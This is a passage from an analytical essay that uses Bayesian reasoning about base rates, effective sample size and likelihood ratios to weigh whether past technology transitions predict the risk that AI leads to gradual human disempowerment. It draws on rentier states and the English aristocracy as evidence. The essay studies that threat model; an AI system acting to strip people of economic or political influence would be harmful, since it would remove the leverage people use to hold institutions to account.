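The other reply is that people can lose their influence without invention stopping. The Soviet Union gave its citizens little say over the economy or the state, but it still built computers and launched the first satellite. A ruling group that profits from a technology has a strong reason to develop it further, so some failures would not have stopped later technologies from building on earlier ones, and a historian could have found those failures on the list.

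## Can related cases tell us more about AI than unrelated ones?

So far, dependence between the cases has only weakened the argument from past technologies, but it can also support that argument. Someone deciding how much to worry about AI needs to know the risk of that one technology, not the average risk of every major technology since farming began. AI is arriving in countries with parliaments, courts, schools and welfare states that have already absorbed electricity and much of computing. If those institutions are why the modern transitions turned out alike, AI should turn out like them too, and these related cases would be more useful than two dozen unrelated ones.

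This is probably the best reply to the objection that the cases are not independent. Much of it is statistically sound, because a dataset's effective sample size depends on what one wants to estimate.

### Forty songs by one singer

*Prior-based Bayesian Information Criterion (PBIC)* (Bayarri, Berger and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one dataset has two effective sample sizes, depending on what is being estimated. The dataset contains several groups of r measurements each, with the same amount of random variation within every group. The effective sample size is r for estimating a single group's average, but close to the total number of measurements for estimating the variation within groups.

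A textbook example shows how large the difference can be. Bayes Rules!, in *Chapter 16 (Normal) Hierarchical Models without Predictors*, analyses the popularity of songs by 44 artists on Spotify. Ratings typically vary by 14.0 points between songs by the same artist and by 15.1 points between artists, so two songs by one artist have a correlation of

15.1² / (15.1² + 14.0²) = 0.54.

The data include forty songs by Frank Ocean. For estimating the average popularity of songs, they are equivalent to only 1.8 songs by different artists, by Kish's formula. They are much more useful for predicting the popularity of his next song, which the model gives an 80% chance of a popularity rating between 51 and 88. For Mohsen Beats, an artist with no songs in the data, the same model implies a range of roughly 26 to 79.

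*Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, 2026) studies how well a model built on data from several hospitals predicts outcomes in a hospital that supplied none. It splits the average squared error into three parts: errors in the estimated model, differences between hospitals, and differences between patients in the same hospital. Only the first part shrinks as data accumulate. In the main simulation the other two are 4 and 1, so the error can't fall below 5. Spreading 200 observations over 40 hospitals instead of 5 reduced the error from 5.90 to 5.21. If the new hospital's own average were known, the limit would be 1.

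### A fifteenth modern transition

We can make the same comparison for technologies with the beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate. Suppose, for example, that the average rate across clusters is 10% and ρ is 0.5. The clusters' failure rates then follow a beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

This distribution has the weight of only one past case (a + b = 1), so the 14 modern transitions without a failure easily outweigh it. The predicted risk for a fifteenth transition in the same cluster is

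0.1 / (1 + 14) = 0.67%.

For the first transition in a new cluster, the risk stays at 10%. The modern successes don't lower it, because we fixed the average across clusters in advance and the new cluster's rate is a fresh draw. *Bayesian Survival Analysis Using the rstanarm R Package* (2020) describes software that handles new clusters this way, drawing their characteristics at random many times. If we do the same here, about 62% of clusters have a failure rate below 1% and about 8% have a rate above 50%, so the 10% is an average over many nearly safe clusters and a few very risky ones. The fourteen successes are strong evidence that the modern cluster isn't one of the very risky ones.

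The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| ρ | Effective size of the 14 cases for the overall average | Risk for a 15th case in the cluster | Risk for a new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 2.2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.67% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.18% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the 14 cases become weaker evidence about transitions in general but stronger evidence about the next transition of the same kind. In the top row, we learn nothing from the record because all clusters have the same rate, which we already know.

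Defenders who use this reply to argue that AI's risk is low are assuming that shared institutions tie the modern cases closely together. They can't also treat the 24 cases as nearly independent to get a low bound on the general failure rate. Their result also depends on the average they start from. The 0.67% is one fifteenth of the stipulated average, so a pessimist who puts the average at 30% gets 2%.

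### Does AI belong to the modern cluster?

The 0.67% applies to AI only if AI belongs with the 14. If it does so with probability q, its risk is

q × 0.67% + (1 − q) × 10%.

With a 90% chance of membership, the risk is 1.6%, and with a 50% chance it is 5.3%.

Of the 1.6%, one percentage point comes from the 10% chance that AI doesn't belong to the group. Further modern successes could reduce only the other 0.6 points. Doubling the record to 28 transitions without a failure would lower the total to 1.3%, while raising the chance that AI belongs from 90% to 95% would lower it to 1.1%.

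Whether AI belongs with these cases therefore matters more than how many there are, and counting them can't settle that. The 14 earlier successes were equally probable whether or not a later technology would belong with them, so by Bayes' theorem they don't change q. Finding ten more clean cases would lower the figure for the modern cluster but would give no new information about whether AI belongs in it.

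Medical statisticians have to choose a number like q when they supplement the control group of a new trial with patients from old ones. They often use a robust mixture prior, which combines a distribution based on the old trials with a vague one. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes the weight on the vague part as the probability that the new trial's controls differ systematically from the old ones. The statisticians have to choose this weight themselves. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites other researchers who say the choice is difficult, because it depends on how relevant the investigators believe the old data to be.

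The doctors have two advantages over people forecasting AI. First, the weight adjusts once the new trial has results. If the new controls do much worse than the old ones, the model shifts towards the vague part. Second, *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* reports that researchers often choose a weight to keep the rate of false positives acceptable, rather than to express a belief. That makes sense for a method that many trials will use. But the transition to AI will happen only once, and its outcome will arrive too late to correct the forecast.

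The vague part also affects the result. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* gives the uniform distribution, which has an average of 50%, as the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes. If we used it in place of the 10% for a new cluster, a 90% chance of membership would imply a risk of 5.6% instead of 1.6%. Few people would defend 50% as a forecast for AI, but the example shows how much the risk depends on a number we can't estimate from the modern record.

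Narayanan and Kapoor's position fits this framework fairly well, although they don't use these terms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". This resembles the mixture above, in which AI either belongs with the earlier technologies or doesn't. Their critic oliviahelens grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects to concluding from this that AI is continuous with past technologies. The two sides could disagree about this inference even if they agreed on all the historical data.

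### Same institutions, different technology

A fire brigade that has put out 14 house fires will probably put out the next one. Its record is weaker evidence about a fire at a chemical plant, even though the crew, the engines and the training are the same.

Similarly, AI could share the institutions of the modern cluster without sharing its technology. Suppose that the correlation of 0.5 between modern transitions has two sources, with 0.3 due to common institutions and 0.2 due to similarities between the technologies themselves, such as their need for large numbers of human workers. If AI shares only the institutions, its correlation with each of the 14 is 0.3. The best linear prediction, which weights past outcomes so as to minimise the expected squared error, then puts its risk at

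10% × (1 − 14 × 0.3 / 7.5) = 4.4%,

where 7.5 is the design effect, 1 + 13 × 0.5. A 60% chance of full membership gives the same 4.4%, so it makes no difference here whether we think of AI as certainly similar in part or as possibly similar in full. In both cases, even an endless run of modern successes would leave a risk of 4%.

The split between 0.3 and 0.2 is invented, and a defender might reasonably put nearly all the weight on institutions. Courts and elections are general tools that weren't designed for any one technology, and people used them against both railway companies and chemical manufacturers.

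Those institutions have since changed, however. About a third of American employees belonged to a trade union in the mid-1950s, compared with about a tenth today. If unions helped people keep their influence during the spread of mass production, that success is weaker evidence about the present. Other changes may have been for the better. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI is entering a highly regulated world, which was hardly true of the first steam engines. But they also say that successful adoption of AI requires, among other things, reforming "sclerotic institutions", and they consider that reform uncertain.

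The defender could rely only on recent cases, but the four technologies that spread under institutions most like today's, from the computer to nanotechnology, have unfinished transitions. Leaving out the computer, four of the technologies began to spread between 1900 and 1960: the motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production and lean production. If only these four successes count, the risk for the next member of the cluster is 0.1/5, or 2%. If AI has a 90% chance of belonging to the cluster, its risk is 2.8%. If institutions have changed so much since then that only the unfinished transitions are comparable, no completed cases remain and the risk returns to 10%.

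The finished cases are finished because they are old, and the older they are, the less their institutions resemble the ones that have to cope with AI. This seems to me a more serious difficulty than the small number of modern cases. The ten finished modern transitions would give 0.91% instead of 0.67%, which hardly matters.

### Letting the data decide how much to borrow

In most fields, statisticians can estimate how similar groups are instead of having to assume it. The general method is *partial pooling*, which uses a *hierarchical model* with one distribution for the cases in each group and another for the groups themselves.

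A tutorial for the statistical software Stan illustrates partial pooling by estimating the abilities of 18 baseball players after each had batted 45 times in the 1970 season. *Complete pooling* treats the players as equally good and gives everyone a hit rate of 27%. *No pooling* treats them as unrelated and gives estimates from 17% to 40%. *Partial pooling* falls between these extremes, moving each player's own figure some way towards the group's. The rest of the season suggests why this helps. Roberto Clemente's hit rate fell from 40% to 35%, while Max Alvis's rose from 16% to 20%.

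Complete pooling gives a Laplace estimate of 3.8% for all 24 technologies on the list. Without pooling, the same formula gives 6.3% for the modern period, which has 14 successes, and 20% for the medieval and early modern period, which has three. The second estimate is higher only because that period has fewer cases, so it isn't evidence that sailing ships and printing were three times as dangerous as electricity and the motor car. A hierarchical model would reduce the gap by using data from all the periods to estimate the rate for each.

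How much information the groups should share depends on how much they really differ. *Hierarchical Bayes*, a set of online notes, gives a simple way to estimate this by taking the variance of the groups' averages and subtracting the part that chance alone would produce. If nothing is left, the method estimates no difference between groups and pools them completely. There is variation to measure among the baseball players, but every period in the technology list has an observed failure rate of zero, so the formula finds no difference between periods and pools them all. An analyst who used it on the list would conclude that a technology from a new period is as safe as any other, only because no past transition failed.

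A full Bayesian model avoids that conclusion by starting with a prior for how much groups differ, but a record without failures would barely correct that prior. *Lecture 11*, from a statistics course, describes a similar case with only two schools, where the lecturer had to choose the variance between them by hand. If the variance is set too low, the model makes the groups too similar, and if it is set too high, the estimate for each group uses too little of the data from the others.

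Even with a richer record, we would still have to judge whether AI belongs with the related cases. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) reanalyses a drug trial that covered ten subtypes of a disease. Assuming that all ten belonged together made the estimate for each subtype as precise as one from 54 to 78 patients. Allowing for a subtype that didn't belong could make that figure considerably smaller, though it was still much larger than the number of patients who had that subtype. The trial had at least some patients in each subtype whose responses could be compared with the rest, but the transition to AI has no outcome yet to compare with other cases.

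## Can past cases test the claim that AI is different?

Whether AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the railway depends partly on why those transitions went well. If the reason still holds, AI will probably go well too, but if AI removes it, even many past successes give little reason to expect another.

Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to economies and governments needing human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies depend on people as workers and customers, and most customers have money because they can do useful work.

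Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials. They also need most people to obey the law without being forced, because the police cannot compel everyone all the time. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had good reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to keep the army and the police on his side, since they can refuse his orders or stand by during a coup.

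AI could weaken all of these ties at once. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and use AI for administration, surveillance and war. People might still vote, but a strike or a mutiny would no longer hurt anyone in power. The state could protect people's standard of living by paying everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would also give the state economic power over its citizens and leave them with little economic influence on the state.

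David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks liberal democracy spread because countries with free, educated citizens had better armies and more productive economies than their rivals, rather than because of moral progress.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the paper by asking when humans were ever in control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that no single group ever was, but that systems used to break down when they treated people badly enough, because they needed people to run. This seems to be the right reading of the argument, which requires only that rulers had to keep people alive, able to work and reasonably cooperative.

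### Two hypotheses that predict the same record

Institutions might adjust to new technologies whether or not they need people (the *resilience hypothesis*), or only while they need people (the *need hypothesis*).

Human work stayed necessary in all 24 transitions on the list. Farms needed field hands, factories needed machine operators, and computers needed programmers. If both hypotheses give the same failure rate p for transitions of this kind, and the transitions are independent, each gives a clean record a probability of (1 − p)^24. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is on one hypothesis than on the other, is therefore

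(1 − p)^24 / (1 − p)^24 = 1.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the two hypotheses after seeing the record are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Because the ratio is 1, someone who gave the need hypothesis a 30% chance before seeing the record should still give it 30% afterwards. The ratio would still be 1 with 2,400 transitions, and dependence between the cases wouldn't change it as long as both hypotheses implied the same dependence.

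A gardener who has watered all 24 of her houseplants every week and never lost one doesn't know whether they could do without water. She won't find out by buying 200 more plants and watering those too. She would learn more by leaving one plant dry for a month.

The factor in dispute, whether human work stays necessary, has been the same in every past case, so more cases of the same sort can't show what effect it has. More cases would help if the only problem were a small sample. The upper bound of 11.7% applies only to transitions in which human work stays necessary.

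The ratio is exactly 1 only if the two hypotheses imply the same failure rate for past transitions. Someone who thinks institutions that depend on a balance of power are fragile might expect them to fail in 3% of past transitions rather than 1%. In that case, 24 independent transitions without a failure would favour resilience by a factor of 1.6. But this factor comes entirely from the assumed rates, and the need hypothesis doesn't require a higher failure rate while people still have their leverage.

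History rules out a stronger version of the need hypothesis, that people have influence *whenever* rulers need their work. Plantation owners in the Caribbean depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them no say. Medieval lords needed peasants too. The defensible claim is that people in general keep their influence *only if* someone needs them, and that other conditions also matter.

### "They said that about every technology"

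One reply is that people have often called their own technology unprecedented. In 1964, a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that automated machines would soon produce almost without limit and need less and less human labour. American employment has more than doubled since then. Mistaken warnings like this one give us a reason to doubt new ones.

The risk from this mechanism is the chance that AI removes the need for human work, multiplied by the chance that people then lose their influence for good. False alarms like the one in 1964 can lower only the estimate of the first chance. The machines never did remove the need for human work, so nobody saw what would have happened to people's influence if they had.

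Kulveit and colleagues also explain why they expect this alarm to be different. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to tasks that the machines couldn't do. A calculator does sums, but someone still has to decide which sums are worth doing. AI systems increasingly do both, so there may eventually be no tasks left for people to move to. We can't tell from the history of calculators whether this will happen, because it depends on facts about AI.

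Another reply is that every new case differs from the old ones in some respect. The railway was the first form of land transport faster than a horse, and electricity was the first source of power that people could send along a wire. If any new feature were enough to make past cases irrelevant, nobody could learn from experience.

A difference between AI and earlier technologies matters if the factor that changed helped produce the earlier outcomes. Several accounts of why Britain extended the vote depend on the government's need for workers, soldiers and taxes, so the loss of that need is more likely to matter than most differences. This explanation is plausible, but it still needs testing. If it is true, rulers who needed people less should have listened to them less, and historians can look for places where that happened.

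In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He says that in their scenario society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition, whereas in real history people form movements, change their minds and fight back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

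This is a good criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as automatic. It is weaker as evidence for the resilience hypothesis, because past movements succeeded in societies that needed their members' work. Unions won concessions largely by stopping production. Jedlička's point may be strongest as a claim about timing. If people see the need for their work declining, they can use their leverage, while they still have it, to secure laws and property. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major upheaval before such AI exists. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, since companies that profit from replacing workers would also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

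### States that live on oil

The closest thing to a test case may be a state that lives on oil. Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a government that gets most of its income from selling a resource, and so has little need to tax its people. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an illustration. They say that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, but they present no data on either claim.

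*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, also applies the example to AI without testing it. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) gives a more typical picture of the Gulf. In 2001, most Gulf states employed over 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Their rulers gave citizens comfortable jobs but very little political power. If the need hypothesis is right, people in a wealthy AI economy might get much the same treatment, at least for a while.

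The statistical evidence is mixed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. But oil may not have been the cause, since the Gulf states were monarchies before anyone found oil there. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't lead to more authoritarian government. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil in the 1970s, and that the harmful effect appears after that.

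That reply is plausible, because the theory is about money that reaches the government. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence. The oil states aren't independent cases either. Many are neighbours with similar political traditions, and all of them gained from the 1973 jump in oil prices.

Most of these countries were not democracies when the oil money arrived. They can help test whether oil stops people from *gaining* influence, but the worry about AI is that people will *lose* influence they already have. Only a few cases are relevant to that worry. Norway discovered its large oil fields in 1969 and is still a democracy, though its government also collects ordinary taxes and Norwegians still do most of the country's work. Venezuela was a democracy for about forty years while it depended on oil, and then its elected government dismantled the checks on its own power.

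Oil reduced rulers' need for *citizens'* work and taxes, but no ruler has yet been able to do without human work altogether. In the United Arab Emirates, about nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work in private companies, and human soldiers and police officers protect the rulers. If the link between oil and autocracy is real, it supports the need hypothesis only for cases where rulers still need some human work. Nobody knows whether the effect would be stronger, or of a different kind, if they needed none.

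The case of retired people favors the resilience hypothesis. They do little paid work and receive a large share of public spending, yet governments in rich democracies are often afraid to cut their pensions. A defender of the need hypothesis can answer that pensioners have working children, and that workers protect pensions because they expect to draw one. Pensioners would have no such allies if nobody worked. Mowshowitz also doubts that paying taxes gives people political influence. He puts more weight on their ability to rebel and on the system's need for their labor.

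### What happened to the English aristocracy?

In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gives an example in which the ruling class lost its importance. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had all the political connections. Then industry created an enormous new source of wealth, and most of it went to other people. Something similar happened to the monarchy, which once had great power and is now ceremonial.

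Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, gives a fuller version of the argument in reply to the idea that people will stay in charge of an AI economy because they will own it. The aristocrats owned the capital of their day, but the most profitable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, which landowners knew little about. New firms made much of the profit, and many grew by reinvesting their earnings, so they needed little aristocratic money.

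Millidge adds that incumbents lose ground unless they capture nearly all the new wealth. If their share of the economy shrinks by 1% in each economic generation, it halves in 69 generations. If they lose half of their share each time, they have 3% of the economy left after five generations. Millidge thinks that incumbents probably capture less than half of the value in practice, and that faster growth makes the generations shorter.

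Duvenaud tentatively believes that the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), which uses official valuations of hereditary peers' estates after their deaths, doesn't support this for most of the period it covers. On average, peers didn't become poorer during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, in absolute terms or relative to others. Serious decline began only with the Second World War, and from the 1980s their estates recovered to Victorian levels, adjusted for inflation. However, the figures start in 1858, when the Industrial Revolution was already well advanced, and leave out wealth tied up in family settlements. Between the wars, rich businessmen with new titles also raised the average, which hid a decline among the older families.

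Millidge's claim is about relative power, and the historical record gives that claim more support. The New York Review of Books describes how the Liberals used the Parliament Act of 1911 to take away the House of Lords' power to block most laws. That was about three decades before the peers' wealth began to decline seriously. Rich people can evidently lose political power while keeping their money, so a generous income from AI profits wouldn't guarantee influence.

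Allen (2009) links the aristocracy's rise and fall to its usefulness. He argues that its elaborate customs, which look irrational today, were necessary for it to succeed in the pre-industrial world, and that this also explains why it didn't survive the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, the example fits the need hypothesis fairly well.

But the aristocrats lost their influence to other people. Parliament passed the 1911 Act after two general elections, and over the following decades more people gained a say in how Britain was governed. For people in general, that was a success. The example also comes from a peaceful country where many noble families survived. Some readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of the nobility are still rich, and others that nobody notices the royal families that disappeared. A fair count would include France and China as well as England.

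The example does show that the phrase "institutions adapt" is ambiguous, because an institution can survive a transition without protecting the people who depend on it. Parliament adapted very well to the industrial age, partly by ceasing to serve the group that used to run it.

### Can one well-studied case replace many?

Historians don't have to treat each transition as a single success or failure. They can read the letters, speeches and laws it left behind to find out why it went as it did. Political scientists call this *process tracing*, and Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, show how to do it with probabilities:

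1. State specific rival explanations and say how plausible each one was beforehand.
2. For each clue, imagine that one explanation is true and ask how surprising the clue would be. Then do the same for its rival.
3. Divide the two probabilities to get a likelihood ratio, and multiply the ratios for all the clues.

The rival hypotheses have to be specific because the same clue can be strong evidence against one and useless against another. Suppose the police find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the alternative is the suspect's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it.

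Fairfield and Charman recommend converting each ratio to decibels by taking 10 × log₁₀ of the ratio. A piece of evidence that is ten times as probable under one explanation as under its rival then has a weight of 10 decibels, and weights can be added instead of multiplied. They suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as the threshold for decisive evidence. In their example, they use six pieces of evidence to compare four explanations of a 2005 Chilean tax reform.

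The same method can test whether the government's need for ordinary people helped them gain influence in Britain. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30. One explanation, *wartime need*, is that the government gave way because it had come to depend on millions of soldiers and workers. A rival explanation, *campaigning*, is that decades of argument had already won over most members of Parliament and the war affected only the date. The ratios below are illustrative judgments.

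| Clue | Ratio of wartime need to campaigning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Act let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19 and barred most conscientious objectors for five years | 10 | +10 dB |
| It excluded women under 30, although young women had done much of the work in munitions factories | 0.5 | −3 dB |
| Herbert Asquith, a former prime minister and long-standing opponent of votes for women, said in 1917 that their war work had changed his mind | 2 | +3 dB |

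The total is 10 decibels. If the two explanations were equally plausible to begin with, wartime need now has odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

Asquith's statement gets a low weight because, under either explanation, a politician who wanted to abandon a losing position would welcome such an excuse. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that someone made a statement as the evidence, not the truth of what they said. They also warn that clues can overlap, which is the same problem as with the 12 couples, but within a single case. If the rules about soldiers and objectors already show how much the war was on politicians' minds, Asquith's remark may add nothing. Dropping it would reduce the probability to 83%.

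The first ratio is also open to dispute. A Parliament at war might have punished objectors whatever its reasons for extending the vote. If that ratio is lowered from 10 to 2.5 and the others stay the same, the probability falls to 71%. Fairfield and Charman admit that numbers like these involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", and think the main benefit is showing exactly where two scholars disagree. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) defend the method against critics who doubt that it is worth the effort.

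After the war, most of the soldiers went home and many women left the factories, so the wartime need for them was gone. They kept their votes, and in 1928 Parliament gave women the vote on the same terms as men. People who gained influence because the government needed them kept it after that particular need had passed, which is some evidence for the resilience hypothesis. The evidence is limited because the British state still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

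A well-documented case can make up for a small sample when the question is what caused something, because it can yield dozens of clues, while a tally records only the case's outcome. But if no government has ever existed that had no need for human work, even complete historical records can't show how one would behave.

### How would anyone know that the need was disappearing?

If history can't supply the missing case, researchers can only watch whether AI creates it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Other obvious measures are employment statistics and AI companies' estimates of how much of their own research they have automated. Each of these measures has a weakness that can be seen from the oil states or from simple arithmetic.

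Employment figures count the people who have jobs, which can differ from the number of workers an economy needs. The Gulf states kept most of their working citizens on the public payroll because they could afford to. A government with large revenues from AI could do the same, and its employment figures would stay high long after it had stopped depending on its workers. A fall in employment is ambiguous too. Power looms ruined Britain's handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century, and Parliament refused their pleas for a minimum wage, but overall demand for human work kept growing.

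A company's estimate of its own automation is more relevant, since research is among the hardest work people do. But the company chooses the tasks and often judges the results, and it may gain from impressive figures. A high share of automated work also doesn't mean that people have become nearly unnecessary. If AI does 90% of a research project instantly and at no cost, and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the project takes a tenth of the time, and all of that time is human work. Researchers who can do the last 10% become more valuable than before, and their value collapses only when AI can do that part too.

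Wages might follow the same path. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over tasks at a steady pace until none are left. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages and full employment would therefore be consistent with the resilience hypothesis, the need hypothesis, and the view that AI will never replace most human work.

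## How much weight should the base rate carry against arguments specific to AI?

Neither history nor today's wages can show whether AI will break the link between people's work and their influence, so any estimate of that risk has to combine a base rate from past technologies with arguments specific to AI. The weight of the base rate should depend on how many independent cases it comes from and how sure one is of the arguments.

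### Updating in odds form

The base rate and the arguments specific to AI are easiest to combine using odds. A 1/26 probability of failure corresponds to odds of 1 to 25. To update these odds, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, as in the comparison of the resilience and need hypotheses. Here the ratio is the probability of the evidence if the transition will fail, divided by its probability if the transition will go well.

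Suppose 100 of a town's 2,600 homes lose power each winter, so the odds for any one home are 1 to 25. Half of the homes that lose power are on an old overhead line, compared with a tenth of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 5. If you learn that a friend lives on the old line, the odds for her home rise to 5 to 25, a probability of 1 in 6. The old line serves 50 of the homes that lose power and 250 of the others, so counting homes also gives 50 out of 300, or 1 in 6.

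With 24 independent transitions and no failures, the Laplace estimate is 1/26, so AI starts with odds of failure of 1 to 25. If the 24 count as only 5 independent cases, the estimate is 1/7 and the odds are 1 to 6. Most of the effective sample sizes calculated for the list so far fall between 4 and 8. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 5 then raises the risk to 17% with 24 cases and to 45% with 5.

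If n cases include no failures, the odds of a failure in the next case are 1 to n + 1, so arguments specific to AI need a likelihood ratio of n + 1 to bring the odds to even. That ratio is 25 for the full list and 6 for five effective cases.

| Likelihood ratio of the argument | 24 cases | 10 cases | 5 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| 2 | 7% | 15% | 25% |
| 5 | 17% | 31% | 45% |
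| 10 | 29% | 48% | 63% |
| 25 | 50% | 69% | 81% |

Freitas-Groff recommends this method for adjusting a base rate to account for intuitive arguments. The ratio is hard to choose because nobody can look one up for an argument about AI.

The likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by how often the evidence turns up in transitions that go well, because a probability can't exceed 1. Machines took over some human tasks in most past transitions, and we are counting all of those as successes, so the fact that AI takes over some tasks has a ratio close to 1. A feature can have a ratio of 5 only if it occurs in at most a fifth of successful transitions, and a ratio of 25 only if it occurs in at most one in 25.

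An argument's persuasiveness is a poor guide to its likelihood ratio, because clever people can write a convincing case for either side. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI's future depend more on people's beliefs about the history of technology than on technical facts. They cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worries to being "mildly depressed".

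### When the argument may be wrong

A likelihood ratio suits evidence that varied across past transitions, such as how fast a technology spread. It suits the argument of Kulveit and his colleagues less well. If they are right that people kept their influence because others needed their work, the clean record doesn't apply to an AI that removes this need; otherwise it applies as before.

We can average over the two possibilities, as we did for whether AI belongs to the modern cluster. Suppose the argument has a 20% chance of being right and would imply a 50% risk of failure, and that the risk otherwise equals the base rate. The total risk is then

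20% × 50% + 80% × 3.8% = 13%

with 24 independent cases, and

20% × 50% + 80% × 14.3% = 21%

with five. Reducing the sample from 24 cases to five now multiplies the risk by 1.6. With a fixed likelihood ratio of 5, it multiplied the risk by 2.7.

| Chance that the argument is right | Risk with 24 cases | Risk with 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 6% | 16% |
| 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 50% | 27% | 32% |

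If the argument has a 20% chance of being right, it alone contributes ten percentage points of the risk, and no number of past successes could remove them. Someone who wants to bring the total below 10% has to find fault with the argument.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point more generally. He says we must allow for errors in our own assessment of a risk, and that this "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks". A 3.8% estimate could be wrong for reasons unrelated to Kulveit and his colleagues, for example because somebody misjudged how the transition to printing or iron turned out.

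A fair estimate has to include arguments specific to AI that lower the risk as well as those that raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, which would give institutions time to react. Suppose this argument has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, meaning it multiplies the odds of failure by 1/3, and an independent argument for danger has a ratio of 5. With 24 cases, the odds are 1/25 × 5 × 1/3, or 1 to 15, and the risk is 6%. With five cases, it is 22%.

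### Counting "AI is different" twice

A forecaster can easily use the same fact twice in these calculations. Suppose she thinks AI is different because it could replace nearly all human work. She therefore discards all but five of the 24 technologies as irrelevant and gets a risk of 14%. She then presents the replacement of human work as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, and ends up with 45%. Using the fact only to discard cases would have given 14%, and using it only as evidence would have given 17%.

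Some good reasons to reduce the sample have nothing to do with AI. For example, the railway and the iron steamship spread in the same decades, and Japan's health insurance followed Germany's. One test is whether a reason would still hold if the next big technology were a better battery. The overlap between the railway and the steamship would matter just as much for batteries, so it should reduce the sample size. The replacement of human work should be counted among the arguments about AI, since it wouldn't matter for batteries.

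Optimists can make the same mistake. Someone might start from odds of 1 to 25 because institutions have always adapted, and then reduce them to 1 to 75 because institutions are good at adapting. The second step counts the same evidence twice unless it rests on something outside the historical record, such as how today's regulators are handling AI.

Arguments can overlap too. If three arguments each had a ratio of 5 and were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 125 and raise the risk from 3.8% to 83%. But suppose the three are that AI will replace workers, that governments will stop depending on taxes from wages, and that strikes will lose their force. The second and third largely follow from the first, so together the three should multiply the odds by little more than 5.

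Changing the sample size can also change the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone argues that AI is dangerous because, unlike any past technology, it could do without human work. To calculate the ratio, she has to estimate how common this feature is among successful transitions, using only the past cases. By Laplace's formula, a feature that appeared in none of 24 independent successes has an estimated frequency of 1/26. The ratio is then at most 26, which it reaches if every failure would have the feature. With five independent successes, the estimated frequency is 1/7 and the ratio is at most 7.

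Multiplying these ratios by the starting odds gives odds of at most 26 to 25 (a 51% risk) with 24 cases and 7 to 6 (54%) with five. If only half of all failures would have the feature, the risks fall to 34% and 37%. Sample size now makes little difference, because a smaller sample raises the base rate but also makes it harder to claim that the feature is rare among successes. It would be inconsistent to use five cases for the base rate and all 24 to show that AI is unprecedented.

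Both of the higher figures are close to 50%, which is what the uniform prior gives with no data. That is reasonable, since none of the 24 cases shows what happens when nobody needs human work. But these figures aren't forecasts, and few people would choose the uniform prior if they thought about it.

### The outside view

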